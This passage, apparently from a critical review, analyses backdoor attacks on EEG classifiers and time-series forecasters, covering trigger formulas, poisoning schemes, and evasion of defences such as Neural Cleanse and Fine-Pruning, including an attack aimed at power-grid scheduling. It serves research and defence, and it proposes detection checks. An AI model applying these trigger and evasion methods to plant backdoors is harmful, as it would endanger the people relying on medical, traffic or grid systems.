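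With the term that spreads out the trigger's frequencies, ASR stayed above 80% throughout. Without it, removing everything above 30 Hz reduced ASR to chance on the emotion and motor-imagery data, as one would expect if the search had put the whole trigger at high frequencies.

The epilepsy result does not support the same conclusion, because ASR without the spreading term was at chance before any filtering. Removing the low frequencies raised it to 86.4%. Perhaps EEGNet ignored a high-frequency trigger until the filter removed the stronger low frequencies, but a failed training run would look the same.

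Liu and colleagues tried one filter at a time. The 8 to 30 hertz filter common in motor-imagery research removes both low and high frequencies, so it would leave fewer of the trigger's frequencies.

### Four defences

Liu and colleagues also report that Professor X evaded Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and Fine-Pruning. In each case, features other than a realistic spectrum could help explain the result.

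Neural Cleanse looks for one class that stands out, but Professor X plants a backdoor in every class. Its change to the signal, like TSBA's, extends over the whole trial, which Neural Cleanse handles poorly.

STRIP overlays each input with others, which changes an EEG signal's amplitude at every frequency. Professor X's trigger consists of particular amplitudes, so the overlay probably destroys it. This would explain why, in the tests, predictions varied about as much for triggered inputs as for clean ones.

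Despite its name, Spectral Signatures examines the model's internal representations, not the frequencies of the EEG. It showed no clear separation between 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned samples. This means the poisoned samples are hard to distinguish from clean ones inside EEGNet, but it doesn't show that their EEG spectra look normal.

Fine-Pruning had little effect on ASR until it had removed about 70% of the neurons. The version of EEGNet in these tests has only four filters in each of its last two convolutional layers, so there may have been few spare neurons to remove.

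### How close the samples stay to real EEG

Combining parts of two genuine trials does not necessarily produce a genuine-looking one, though Liu and colleagues reason that the poisoned samples are real because the triggers are real. The attack changes only half of the electrodes. Nearby electrodes normally pick up much of the same activity, so a changed electrode next to an unchanged one could show a difference that real recordings rarely contain.

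The formula also makes the poisoned samples too similar to each other. All poisoned samples of a class share one trigger, so the trigger's part of the new amplitude is constant. Only a fifth of the natural variation remains:

$$\text{SD}(A') = (1-\alpha)\,\text{SD}(A_x) = 0.2\,\text{SD}(A_x).$$

If the genuine amplitudes at one electrode and frequency average 4 microvolts with a standard deviation of 2, and the trigger's amplitude is 5, the poisoned amplitudes average 4.8 with a standard deviation of only 0.4, and none can fall below 4. Each value is plausible by itself, but together they form a narrow cluster. In the motor-imagery data, such clusters would appear at about 130 combinations of electrode and frequency (11 electrodes and about 12 frequencies). A defender could search each class for groups of trials whose amplitudes are this similar at many frequencies. This check follows directly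 from how the attack works, but Liu and colleagues did not test it, and natural variation between people would complicate it.

Liu and colleagues assessed visibility with plots and did not ask EEG experts to look for the poisoned samples. When the reward includes the high-frequency term, the altered waveforms nearly coincide with the originals. Without the term, the researchers describe the change as conspicuous, even though the amplitudes still come from real EEG. The choice of high frequencies therefore accounts for much of the invisibility.

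### PoisonEEG and Spatialspectral-Backdoor

*PoisonEEG* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler version of the attack. Its four authors all worked on Professor X, and the attack has the same three stages: using a real trial as the trigger, choosing electrodes and frequency bands with reinforcement learning, and blending the spectra. The main difference is that PoisonEEG has a single target class. Song and colleagues tested it on emotion recognition and motor imagery, and call it covert and robust. But because it blends spectra in the same way as Professor X, its poisoned samples should form the same kind of narrow clusters.

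Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) also combine electrode selection with changes to the spectrum in *Spatialspectral-Backdoor*, choosing the channels that matter most for the task. On public BCI competition data, they report an average ASR of 97.1% and a clean accuracy of 85.2%. Attacks on the spectrum can therefore work on classifiers that have learned their task well, which Professor X's motor-imagery results could not show.

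### A trigger that mixes channels

Another way to avoid unnatural frequencies is to use a spatial filter, which replaces each EEG channel with a weighted sum of all the channels at the same moment. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use such a filter as a trigger in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Meng also led the work on the narrow period pulse.

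If *X* is a trial with *C* channels, the triggered version is

$$X' = WX, \qquad W = I + N,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the trial unchanged, and *N* contains random numbers. To limit the distortion, the attacker sets *N* to zero for half of the channels. The attacker applies the same *W* to 5% of the training trials and relabels them as the target class, so this is a dirty-label attack. Applying *W* to a new trial then activates the backdoor.

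This attack is a counterexample to the claim that waveform triggers inevitably introduce unnatural frequencies. A weighted sum of channels contains only frequencies already in those channels, although it can change their strength at each electrode. The filter also works on one moment at a time, so unlike TSBA or Professor X, it does not need a complete trial. But the attacker needs access to the victim's signal processing to apply the filter while the system is in use.

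Meng and colleagues tested the filter on error-related negativity, motor-imagery and P300 data, with three neural networks and traditional pipelines. When the models were tested on a person who was not in the training data, ASR was between 90% and 99.9%. When training and test trials came from the same person, it ranged from 41% to 97%. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the much smaller training sets. With EEGNet, average ASR was about 50% when 1% of the training data was poisoned and about 90% when 4% was.

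They also applied the filter to clean models, the baseline that is missing for Professor X. ASR was below 21% in all but one case, where it was 39%. The best ASR, 99.87%, is reported for the traditional pipelines on both error-related negativity and P300, with the same clean accuracy, so one of the two results is probably a copying error.

EEGNet reached 47.9% accuracy on new people in the motor-imagery dataset. Liu and colleagues reached 32.7% on the same dataset, though with shorter trials and different preprocessing. The filter's ASR was 93.6% in the EEGNet setting, so the backdoor worked even when the classifier was not close to guessing.

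The evidence on distortion is weaker because the paper shows no waveforms, spectra or scalp maps for the random filter that serves as the backdoor trigger. Meng and colleagues plot these only for a second filter, and find the changes barely visible. That filter is for evasion attacks, which fool an unmodified model, and it is optimised to increase the classifier's errors while keeping the filtered signal close to the original.

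The size of the random filter's distortion follows approximately from its definition. If the channels have a standard deviation of 1 and the random numbers have variance *v*, the distortion averaged over all channels is

$$\text{RMS} \approx \sqrt{\frac{vC}{2}}.$$

Meng and colleagues give the variance as 0.05. The distortion is then about 0.74 standard deviations for the 22-channel motor-imagery data and 1.18 for the 56-channel error-related negativity data, which is comparable in size to the signal itself. If 0.05 is instead the standard deviation, which programming libraries usually take as input, the figures are 0.17 and 0.26. Even these are larger than TSBA's average trigger, which is about 0.13 standard deviations for a noise-like series. The distortion might still look natural because it consists of real EEG from other channels, but the evasion filter's plots are not evidence that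 it does.

Liu and colleagues seem to have confused the two filters. They say the backdoor filter requires control of training, which it does not, and they built their baseline from the evasion filter's formula. That baseline scored close to chance in most settings, so it is a poor guide to how the random filter would compare with Professor X.

### The stealthiness claims in a later review

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a survey of brain-computer interface security by Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), describes Professor X's samples as visually indistinguishable from clean EEG and says the attack defeats both label-consistency checks and "spectral inspection". The claim about label checks is plausible because the samples are correctly labelled. But the Professor X experiments include no defence that inspects EEG spectra, and the claim about spectral inspection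 may come from the misleading name of the Spectral Signatures defence. The survey also calls the backdoor filter of Meng and colleagues a universal adversarial filter, a name Meng and colleagues use for the evasion filter.

The same review describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers used radio signals to inject false brain waves into the wires of an EEG headset from about three metres away, even through walls, and took control of a speller and a drone. An attacker might use this method to deliver a trigger with a fixed waveform, such as the narrow period pulse. Professor X's trigger would be much harder to send by radio, because its waveform depends on the brain activity the headset is recording at that moment.

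## FreqBack: which frequencies a classifier learns a trigger from

Liu and colleagues built Professor X so that its triggers would contain only frequencies found in real EEG. Huang and colleagues asked which frequencies the classifier responds to, and designed an attack, FreqBack, that puts the trigger in those frequencies. FreqBack calculates a separate trigger for each series by optimisation, without a trigger generator. The attacker controls training, so the victim never sees the poisoned samples.

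*Check Your Other Door!* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2022) had already applied the idea to images by poisoning the frequencies to which a classifier is most sensitive.

### The frequency heatmap

A frequency heatmap shows how much a trained classifier's error rises when someone adds a wave of a single frequency to its inputs. The attacker starts with a classifier *f* trained on clean data and builds a wave *U*ₜ for frequency band *t*. The attacker multiplies the wave by a fixed strength *λ*, adds it to one channel of every series *X* in the training set *D*, and averages the change in cross-entropy:

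$$S_t = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(X,y) \in D} \Big[ \text{CE}\big(f(X + \lambda U_t),\, y\big) - \text{CE}\big(f(X),\, y\big) \Big].$$

For example, if the wave lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to 60%, the cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so this series contributes 0.4 to the average. The attacker repeats the measurement for every frequency and channel. This takes a fraction of a second on a small dataset, but an EEG trial with 15 channels and 224 time points would need up to 3,360 runs of the network.

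Huang and colleagues found that the heatmap depends strongly on the type of network. Two recurrent networks, LSTM and BiRNN (which reads a series in both directions), were most sensitive to low frequencies. Convolutional networks and DynamicConv, which uses self-attention, were more sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

The heatmap measures how easily a wave at a given frequency disturbs a clean model, which may differ from how easily a model learns a trigger at that frequency. The wave can also raise the error by pushing predictions towards any wrong class, while an attacker usually wants a particular one.

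### Does a mismatch explain why earlier attacks fail?

Huang and colleagues argue that the root cause of earlier attacks' poor performance is that their triggers use frequencies the model is not sensitive to.

Their main example is BiRNN on RacketSports, a dataset of smartwatch recordings. They plotted the triggers of three attacks. A static attack replaces part of the series with random noise. PGD, a standard method for making adversarial examples, changes the series in small steps that make the target class more likely. The third attack is TSBA. All three put most of their changes at middle or high frequencies, although BiRNN is most sensitive to low ones.

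The success rates do not fit this explanation well. On RacketSports, the static attack had an ASR of 85% against BiRNN and PGD had 93%, well above their averages of 72% and 74% over the five networks tested. The static attack reached only 33% against the plain convolutional network (CNN), which should be more sensitive to the middle frequencies that the static trigger uses. TSBA reached only 21% against BiRNN, but this test gave each series a random target class, which TSBA's generator cannot handle. With a single target class, TSBA's ASR against BiRNN was 91%.

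### From the heatmap to a trigger

FreqBack optimises the trigger's spectrum *p′*, then converts it into a waveform with the inverse Fourier transform *F*⁻¹ and adds it to the series. For a series with *M* channels and target class *y*ₜ, the attacker minimises

$$\text{CE}\big(f(X + F^{-1}(p')),\, y_t\big) + \frac{\alpha}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert S_m - p'_m \rVert^2 + \beta \Big( \lVert p' \rVert^2 + \lVert F^{-1}(p') \rVert^2 \Big).$$

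The cross-entropy term rewards triggers that make the model output the target class. The term weighted by *α* moves the trigger's spectrum closer to the heatmap, so the trigger changes sensitive frequencies more. The term weighted by *β* penalises large triggers.

The heatmap term compares an increase in error with the strength of a wave. These are different kinds of quantity, and their scales vary widely. The plotted heatmap for BiRNN reaches about 200 on a climate dataset but only about 0.1 on an EEG dataset, so the effect of a given *α* depends heavily on the data and the network.

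The two parts of the *β* term, one for the waveform and one for the spectrum, impose the same limit, because the sum of squares in a spectrum is proportional to the sum of squares in its waveform (Parseval's theorem). They keep the whole trigger small but do not stop it from putting all its strength into a frequency band where real data have almost none. The trigger could therefore still change the spectrum obviously, although Huang and colleagues say that the term prevents obvious changes in both the waveform and the spectrum.

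After making the triggers, the attacker fine-tunes the classifier on clean and poisoned data, then uses the new classifier to improve the triggers. Huang and colleagues repeat this for three rounds and poison 50% of the training data, five times TSBA's original rate.

The attacker also has to optimise a trigger for each new input when the model is in use. This usually takes less than 0.1 seconds, but the optimisation also makes every triggered input an adversarial example. The main results include the clean models' accuracy but not their attack success rate, so it is unclear how much of FreqBack's success depends on the backdoor.

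### How much the heatmap helps

Huang and colleagues tested FreqBack with and without the heatmap term, and with triggers restricted to low or high frequencies. The table shows their results averaged over seven datasets and five networks, with random target classes.

| Frequencies guided by | ASR (%) | CA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7 | 79.6 |
| Low frequencies only | 94.9 | 80.1 |
| High frequencies only | 93.7 | 80.1 |
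| Heatmap | 95.3 | 80.5 |

The heatmap raised ASR by only 0.6 percentage points. Using it gave the highest ASR on three of the seven datasets, although Huang and colleagues write that most of the best results were obtained with the heatmap. Even without it, FreqBack's ASR was about 12 points higher than PGD's on the same datasets.

The FreqBack paper also credits the heatmap with helping the backdoor work on new data. On Epilepsy, a dataset of movement recordings, PGD's ASR fell from 98% on the training data to 80% on the test data, while FreqBack's fell only from 97% to 94%. But FreqBack also scored 94% on the test data without the heatmap, so something else must explain its advantage, perhaps the repeated updating of the triggers and the classifier.

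### Success rates and reruns of earlier attacks

The main experiments use eight datasets, of which only Eye is EEG. The others include share prices, gestures and electricity use. The next table averages the results over all eight datasets and five networks. It gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, relative to training on clean data.

| Attack | Target class | ASR (%) | Loss of CA |
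|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Random | 70 | 10.1 |
| PGD | Random | 82 | 5.0 |
| TSBA | Random | 34 | 8.8 |
| FreqBack | Random | 96 | 1.2 |
| TSBA | Single | 96 | 5.6 |
| FreqBack | Single | 99 | 0.5 |

Jiang and colleagues designed TSBA for single-target attacks, so only the single-target results compare FreqBack with TSBA on TSBA's intended task. In those results, FreqBack's main advantage is that it preserves accuracy better.

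The results on Eye are less precise than they look. The reported percentages imply a test set of 80 series, only 31 of them outside the single target class, so one series changes ASR by about 3 points. TSBA averaged 90% and FreqBack 99%, a difference of roughly three series per network.

The single-target rerun reproduces TSBA's high ASR. The two papers share two datasets, ElectricDevices and UWave, and two networks, TCN and LSTM. The table uses TSBA-A for the original results because the attacker also controls training in the rerun.

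| Dataset and network | ASR, original | ASR, rerun | Loss of CA, original | Loss of CA, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElectricDevices, TCN | 100.0 | 98.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| ElectricDevices, LSTM | 99.4 | 99.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| UWave, TCN | 98.0 | 98.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| UWave, LSTM | 96.4 | 100.0 | 2.8 | −5.7 |

The agreement is close, especially on ElectricDevices. The negative loss means the LSTM was more accurate after the attack, probably because its clean version trained poorly.

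TSBA did not keep the loss of accuracy small on every network. In the rerun, it cut the CNN's accuracy from 60.5% to 29.2% on ElectricDevices and from 75.0% to 48.9% on UWave. A victim would easily notice such losses. Jiang and colleagues had not tested this network, and the rerun's settings may also have contributed.

Huang and colleagues did not rerun TSBA-B, so its results still lack an outside check.

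TimeTrojan was so slow that the FreqBack paper tested it on only three small datasets. With random targets, its average ASR was 89.5% on Epilepsy, against 94.2% for FreqBack, and 95.7% on RacketSports, against 93.1%. TimeTrojan reduced accuracy more than FreqBack did, by 8.5 points against 3.0 on RacketSports. *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* had reported that TimeTrojan usually reached 100% ASR without reducing accuracy. The rerun shows that TimeTrojan can be effective, but not that it always preserves accuracy. The rerun is not an independent check, because three researchers worked on both papers.

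FreqBack is also faster, taking 3.5 seconds to make the triggers for RacketSports. This is a large practical advantage over TimeTrojan, but it saves only about 16 seconds compared with TSBA. A 16-second difference would matter little to most attackers, although Huang and colleagues criticise generative attacks for how much computation they need.

### Stealthiness and defences

Huang and colleagues treat high clean accuracy as a sign that a backdoor is stealthy. They also plot waveforms from Eye and conclude that FreqBack changes fewer points, and by smaller amounts, than other attacks. They do not ask EEG experts to look for the changes, and they do not test whether the altered series as a group differ from real ones.

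Plots of the trigger spectra show that FreqBack's triggers are not always smaller than those of other methods. For BiRNN on Epilepsy, FreqBack's largest changes are about a hundredth the size of TSBA's. For LSTM on Eye, they are three to four times as large as TSBA's and about seven times as large as PGD's. The size of FreqBack's triggers therefore has to be checked for each dataset and network.

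The defence tests cover Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and Feature Shift Tuning, which resets a network's final layer and retrains the whole network. All three examine or repair the trained model, and none checks the spectra of poisoned samples or triggered inputs.

In single-target attacks, Fine-Pruning lowered FreqBack's ASR from 99% to 80% on average over seven datasets. It lowered TSBA's from 95% to 53%, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported that TSBA-A kept about 96%. This rerun of TSBA reproduces its success without a defence but not its resistance to Fine-Pruning. The result is closer to the later test in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, in which TSBA kept 55 to 63%. Fine-Pruning also lowered accuracy by about 10 points for both attacks.

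Neural Cleanse identified FreqBack's target class in only 3 of 15 models. When Huang and colleagues adapted its search to favour changes that match the model's frequency heatmap, it identified the target in 10 of 15. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), the earlier version of the image paper, had already suggested that heatmaps could help defenders.

Removing the backdoor was harder. In five of those ten models, ASR stayed above 90% after retraining, and in another the defence removed the backdoor but left accuracy at 32%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack remains robust even if the defender knows how it works. This holds for many attempts to repair a model, but a victim who detects a backdoor can reject the model instead.

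### Natural frequencies and sensitive frequencies

A model can be very sensitive to a frequency at which a trigger would look unnatural. Whether the trigger looks natural depends on how strong that frequency is in real data and how much its strength varies. The heatmap measures only sensitivity, which depends on how the model's output changes. Huang and colleagues compare their triggers with this heatmap, not with the spectra of the original series.

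Suppose an EEG channel has a strength of 10 microvolts around 10 hertz and 0.5 microvolts above 60 hertz. If the heatmap value is twice as high above 60 hertz as around 10 hertz, FreqBack's heatmap term favours a trigger that is also twice as strong there, for example 1 microvolt above 60 hertz and 0.5 microvolts around 10 hertz. By the same calculation as for Professor X, this trigger raises the power around 10 hertz by 0.25% but makes the power above 60 hertz five times as large. It is therefore well matched to the model but easy to spot in the spectrum.

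*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) makes a related criticism of adversarial examples, arguing that attacks that ignore frequency content are easier to notice. An attacker could address the problem in FreqBack by changing its size penalty to

$$\sum_k \frac{|p'_k|^2}{\sigma_k^2},$$

where *σₖ* is the usual variation in the strength of frequency *k* in real data. This would make changes expensive where real data hardly vary and cheap where they vary a lot. It would not guarantee realistic samples, because it treats each frequency separately and ignores how frequencies and channels vary together.

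The two aims conflict most when a model is sensitive to frequencies that are weak in the data. This may be common with convolutional networks, because many time series are strongest at low frequencies. EEGNet and DeepCNN are convolutional, but Huang and colleagues did not measure the sensitivity of either. The aims are more likely to agree for recurrent networks, and they can also agree for images, which are strongest at low frequencies. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) place triggers at low frequencies in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* and report that the triggers resist both human and frequency inspection.

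The conflict may reduce an attack's success only slightly. In the heatmap comparison, restricting FreqBack's triggers to low frequencies lowered average ASR by only 0.4 points, and on Eye it gave the highest ASR of the four versions, 99.5%. But these results come from an attacker who controls training and poisons half of the data. With fewer poisoned samples, the choice of frequency might matter more. The usual motor-imagery filter would also remove a trigger confined to frequencies below 8 hertz.

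An attacker who only supplies data faces another obstacle, because the heatmap is specific to one model. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacking forecasting models, describes FreqBack's triggers as model-specific. The attacker would have to guess the victim's network or calculate the heatmap on a substitute, and a heatmap from a recurrent network could identify the wrong frequencies for a convolutional one.

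## BackTime and its successors: generated triggers against forecasting models

The attacks described so far make a classifier choose the wrong class. A forecasting model takes recent values of several variables, such as traffic counts from a city's road sensors, and predicts the next ones. The attacker therefore picks a target pattern instead of a class. This is a shape that the forecast should take whenever the input contains the trigger. A false forecast of congestion, for example, could send drivers onto other roads. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the first backdoor of this kind in *BACKTIME*.

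ASR has no direct equivalent in forecasting, because a forecast can match the target pattern to varying degrees. Researchers instead use the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between two series. A low MAE between the forecast and the target pattern on triggered inputs means a strong attack. This MAE needs a baseline, since an ordinary forecast may already resemble the pattern. On clean inputs, the MAE between the forecast and the real future replaces clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues also report the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight.

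### Poisoning one continuous record

The training data form one long table, with a row for each time step and a column for each variable. Training slides a window along this table. In BackTime's usual setup, the window covers 24 rows. The model sees the first 12 and has to predict the other 12, which serve as the label. To poison the data, the attacker writes a trigger into four rows of the table and the target pattern into the next seven.

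A false label is easier to disguise in forecasting than in classification, because a target pattern can be close to the real values, while a class label is either right or wrong. However, anyone who inspects the record sees the target pattern as well as the trigger.

The windows also overlap. Only one window has the whole trigger in its input and the whole pattern in its output. The next six still have the whole trigger in their input, but each has less of the pattern in its output than the window before it. BackTime handles this with "soft identification", which gives more weight in the attack to windows whose output contains more of the pattern.

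The overlap makes the poisoning rate hard to interpret. BackTime poisons 3% of time steps and 30% of variables. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same settings and describes the 3% as the time steps where the attacker makes an edit. Each edit covers 11 time steps, so up to 33% of time steps would contain altered values, or about 10% of all values in the dataset. If the edits were evenly spaced, one would begin every 33 time steps, and every 24-step window would include some altered data.

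### How BackTime makes a trigger

In BackTime, the attacker only supplies data. They need the full training set but don't need to know which model the victim will train on it.

The attacker first trains a forecasting model on clean data and picks the time steps where its error is largest. This probably helps because the model has few reliable cues other than the trigger at those steps.

A graph neural network, which passes information between related variables, then generates the triggers. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, describe the steps. The attacker takes the Fourier transform of each variable's series, keeps the low frequencies, and has a small network turn them into a list of features. The similarity between two variables' features becomes an entry in a matrix *A*. In a simplified form, the generator computes

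$$\hat{g} = A\,X_{\text{bef}}^{\top}\,W,$$

where *X*_bef holds the values just before the trigger and *W* contains learned weights. The trigger for one road sensor therefore depends on recent traffic at related sensors. Unlike TSBA's generator, BackTime's needs no later values, so an attacker could compute its triggers during a live recording.

The attacker limits the trigger's size with

$$g = 0.2\,\sigma \tanh(\hat{g}),$$

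where *σ* is the variable's standard deviation. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 0.2 standard deviations. The limit for the target pattern is 0.4. Training also includes a normalisation loss, which further restrains the trigger.

The 0.2 limit applies to the trigger's distance from the last value before it, not to the change in the data. In the injection formula that Liu and colleagues give, the attacker repeats that last value and adds the generator's output to it. Xiang and colleagues also describe BackTime as overwriting the original values. The trigger can therefore erase a genuine rise or fall. Suppose a sensor with a standard deviation of 100 vehicles counts 300 and then 310, 325, 340 and 360. If the trigger replaces the last four counts, the new counts must lie between 280 and 320, so the final one drops by at least 40 vehicles, twice the nominal limit.

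To train the generator, the attacker has to predict how a model will respond after training on the poisoned data. This is a two-level optimisation:

$$\min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*(\phi)}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{forecast}}\big(f_\theta,\, \tilde{X}(\phi)\big).$$

Here *φ* is the generator's weights, *X̃(φ)* is the record it has poisoned, and *θ* is the weights of a surrogate model used in place of the victim's. The inner problem trains the surrogate on the poisoned record. The outer problem adjusts the generator so that the trained surrogate outputs the target pattern. Solving the inner problem again after every adjustment would take too long, so the attacker alternates between updating the surrogate and updating the generator. As in TSBA, the generator and the model are trained towards the same goal, and there is no discriminator.

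Lin and colleagues used FEDformer, a forecasting network that works partly on frequencies, as the surrogate. They tested the poisoned data on five datasets, including traffic and weather records.

### BadTime: forecasts hundreds of steps ahead

BackTime attacks forecasts of 12 steps, while BadTime, from Xiang and colleagues, attacks forecasts of 96 to 720 steps. At these longer horizons, a short trigger has to influence values far in the future, and the pattern makes up only a tiny part of the training signal.

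BadTime's attacker controls training. It also drops the trigger generator and optimises one trigger for all inputs. The main steps are as follows:

- The attacker poisons 10% of the training windows. In 30% of these, the real future already resembles the target pattern, and in the other 70% it is as different as possible. With only one kind, the model could attribute the pattern to features those windows share and ignore the trigger.
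- A small attention network estimates which variables most influence the target variable. The trigger goes into the two strongest, 14 time steps in each.
- For each of these variables, the attacker finds the delay at which it correlates best with the target variable, and places the trigger that far ahead of the pattern.
- The trigger starts as a copy of real data that came before a stretch resembling the pattern. The attacker then optimises it in turn with the model.

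Two loss terms are meant to keep the trigger inconspicuous. If *τᵢ* is the trigger's value at step *i*, and *m* and *M* are the variable's lowest and highest recorded values, the terms average

$$\max\big(|\tau_i - \tau_{i-1}| - 0.8,\; 0\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \max(m - \tau_i,\, 0) + \max(\tau_i - M,\, 0).$$

The first term penalises sudden jumps, and the second penalises values outside the recorded range. Both are lenient. If the data are in standard deviations, as the reported errors suggest, the first term allows a jump of 0.8 standard deviations without penalty, twice the 0.4 that BackTime's whole trigger can span. The range term would also allow a January temperature in July. By default, the jump term has a weight of 0.01, while the term for hitting the target has a weight of 15.

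Xiang and colleagues tested six models on seven datasets. The table gives results for TimesNet, a convolutional forecasting model, on electricity transformer data. Each figure is the mean absolute error (MAE) between the model's forecast and the false values the attacker wants it to predict.

| Forecast length | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
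| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

Across all models and datasets, BadTime's attack error was 57% lower than BackTime's (0.288 against 0.673), and its clean error was only 0.7% above that of an unpoisoned model. But unpoisoned models had an average attack error of about 0.725, so BackTime hardly worked in this setting. BackTime was designed for short forecasts and for an attacker who cannot alter the training process, so it is a weak baseline for BadTime.

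Choosing the right variables mattered most. Choosing them at random raised the error on the transformer data from 0.312 to 0.589. When the trigger was left as a copy of real data, the error was 0.502, so optimisation accounts for much of the effect. Optimisation also moves the trigger away from the real data, but Xiang and colleagues do not report how far.

In tests on three datasets, fine-tuning on half of the original training data removed 86 to 95% of the backdoor's effect, but fine-tuning on 5% removed only 18 to 52%. *TimeGuard* examined thirteen defences borrowed from other fields and found that they often fail on forecasting models.

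### Separating the trigger from its effect

In BackTime, the target pattern starts immediately after the trigger and at the same moment in every attacked variable. Liu and colleagues wanted the attacker to be able to set a separate delay for each variable. In their example, an attacker acts at 6:00 p.m. to make a forecast show congestion on the main road at 7:00 and on the side roads that drivers would use to avoid it at 6:30.

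Their attack, TDBA (temporally decoupled backdoor attack), tells the generator where the pattern should begin. For a variable with delay *Δ*, each possible starting position *d* gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(d-\Delta)^2}{2}\right).$$

With a delay of three steps, position 3 gets a weight of about 0.40, positions 2 and 4 get 0.24 each, and the other positions share the rest. One version of TDBA adds these weights to BackTime's graph network. Another runs a forecasting model backwards to produce a trigger from the false future. During a live attack, part of that future has not happened yet, so the attacker would have to estimate that part.

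Liu and colleagues also replace tanh with softsign, *x*/(1+|*x*|), which approaches its limit more slowly. For a raw output of 2, tanh gives 96% of the maximum size and softsign 67%. They add a further penalty on the sum of squares, which favours small triggers.

The next table shows the MAE between forecast and pattern, averaged over three models. The random trigger is a fixed random shape, and the copied trigger is a stretch of real data that came before a segment resembling the pattern.

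| Data | Random trigger | Copied trigger | BackTime | TDBA, graph | TDBA, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 13.4 | 7.4 | 23.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 23.3 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 17.2 | 19.7 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 32.0 | 38.5 | 30.8 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 27.3 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 17.8 |
| ETTh1 (transformers) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Liu and colleagues trained each BackTime model for one fixed delay but tested it with random delays, which it could not handle. A seven-step pattern can start at six positions in a 12-step forecast, so the trained delay matched the tested one only about one time in six. This explains how BackTime could do worse than a random trigger on the weather data.

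A stronger reason to think the position weights work is that removing them increased the error. On PEMS03 with the Autoformer model, the error rose by 81% in the graph version and 94% in the other. But the delays tested were at most five steps, or 25 minutes, since the traffic sensors report every five minutes. The motivating example includes delays of up to two and a half hours.

### An attack aimed at running a power network

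Chen and colleagues designed GridTroj to attack the solar and wind power forecasts that a distribution network uses to schedule batteries, voltage controls and electric-car charging. They choose the target pattern by the damage it would cause, because a wrong forecast does no harm if the people or programs using it make the same decision anyway.

To choose when the false pattern should occur, the attacker scales different stretches of the forecast by up to 30% and calculates which change raises the network's operating cost most. The attacker then searches past data for real patterns that would be costly at that time, and adjusts the worst of them within physical limits. A version of BackTime's generator, with position weights much like TDBA's, produces the triggers. The generator's loss includes an estimate of the operational damage, so that a forecast that doesn't match the pattern exactly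 still errs in a harmful direction.

Chen and colleagues simulated three tasks on four standard test networks. The table shows how much worse the result was than the best possible schedule, as a percentage of that schedule's cost or penalty, averaged over the networks.

| Task | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0 | 46.2 | 59.9 | 87.3 |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
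| Both, with car charging | 3.1 | 17.2 | 19.9 | 27.8 |

In one simulated case, the false forecast overestimated solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough in advance. The network then had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging.

Chen and colleagues say their attacker has no access to the model's architecture or training. But their published algorithm trains the forecasting model, using a special loss for the backdoor, and outputs the finished model. The results therefore apply more to an attacker who controls training than to one who only uploads data.

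### How the four papers measure stealthiness

All four papers count a low error on clean inputs as part of stealthiness. Liu and colleagues also measure the error on parts of a triggered forecast that should not change, which captures side effects but not how visible the trigger is. The copied trigger did best by this measure on four of their five datasets. The reported clean and side-effect errors for the graph version of TDBA are the same on PEMS08 as on PEMS03, probably because of a copying error.

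The papers test the altered data themselves with anomaly detectors. All four use USAD, which learns to reconstruct normal data and flags what it reconstructs badly. Lin and Xiang's teams also use GDN, which predicts each variable from related ones, and Chen's team use FCVAE, which takes frequencies into account. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered item as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Three later papers ran USAD on both BackTime and their own attack:

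| Tested by | Data | AUC, BackTime | AUC, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Traffic | 0.53–0.57 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Six datasets | 0.43–0.70 | 0.44–0.58 |
| Chen and colleagues | Solar and wind power | 0.66 | 0.50 |

How hard BackTime's altered data is to detect depends on the dataset. The detector GDN reached an AUC of 0.80 on one of the transformer datasets. But when set to raise false alarms on 5% of the clean data there, it caught only about 6% of the altered data, so it would have been of little practical use at that setting.

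The new attacks' low detection scores should be read with some caution. Liu and colleagues count only the time steps with triggers as anomalies. They count the steps with the false target pattern as normal, although the attacker altered those too, so a detector that flagged them would get a worse score. Xiang and colleagues test the detectors on BackTime's poisoned series but only on BadTime's triggered inputs, because BadTime's victim never sees the poisoned training data. This fits the two kinds of attacker, but it gives the detectors more altered data to find in BackTime's case.

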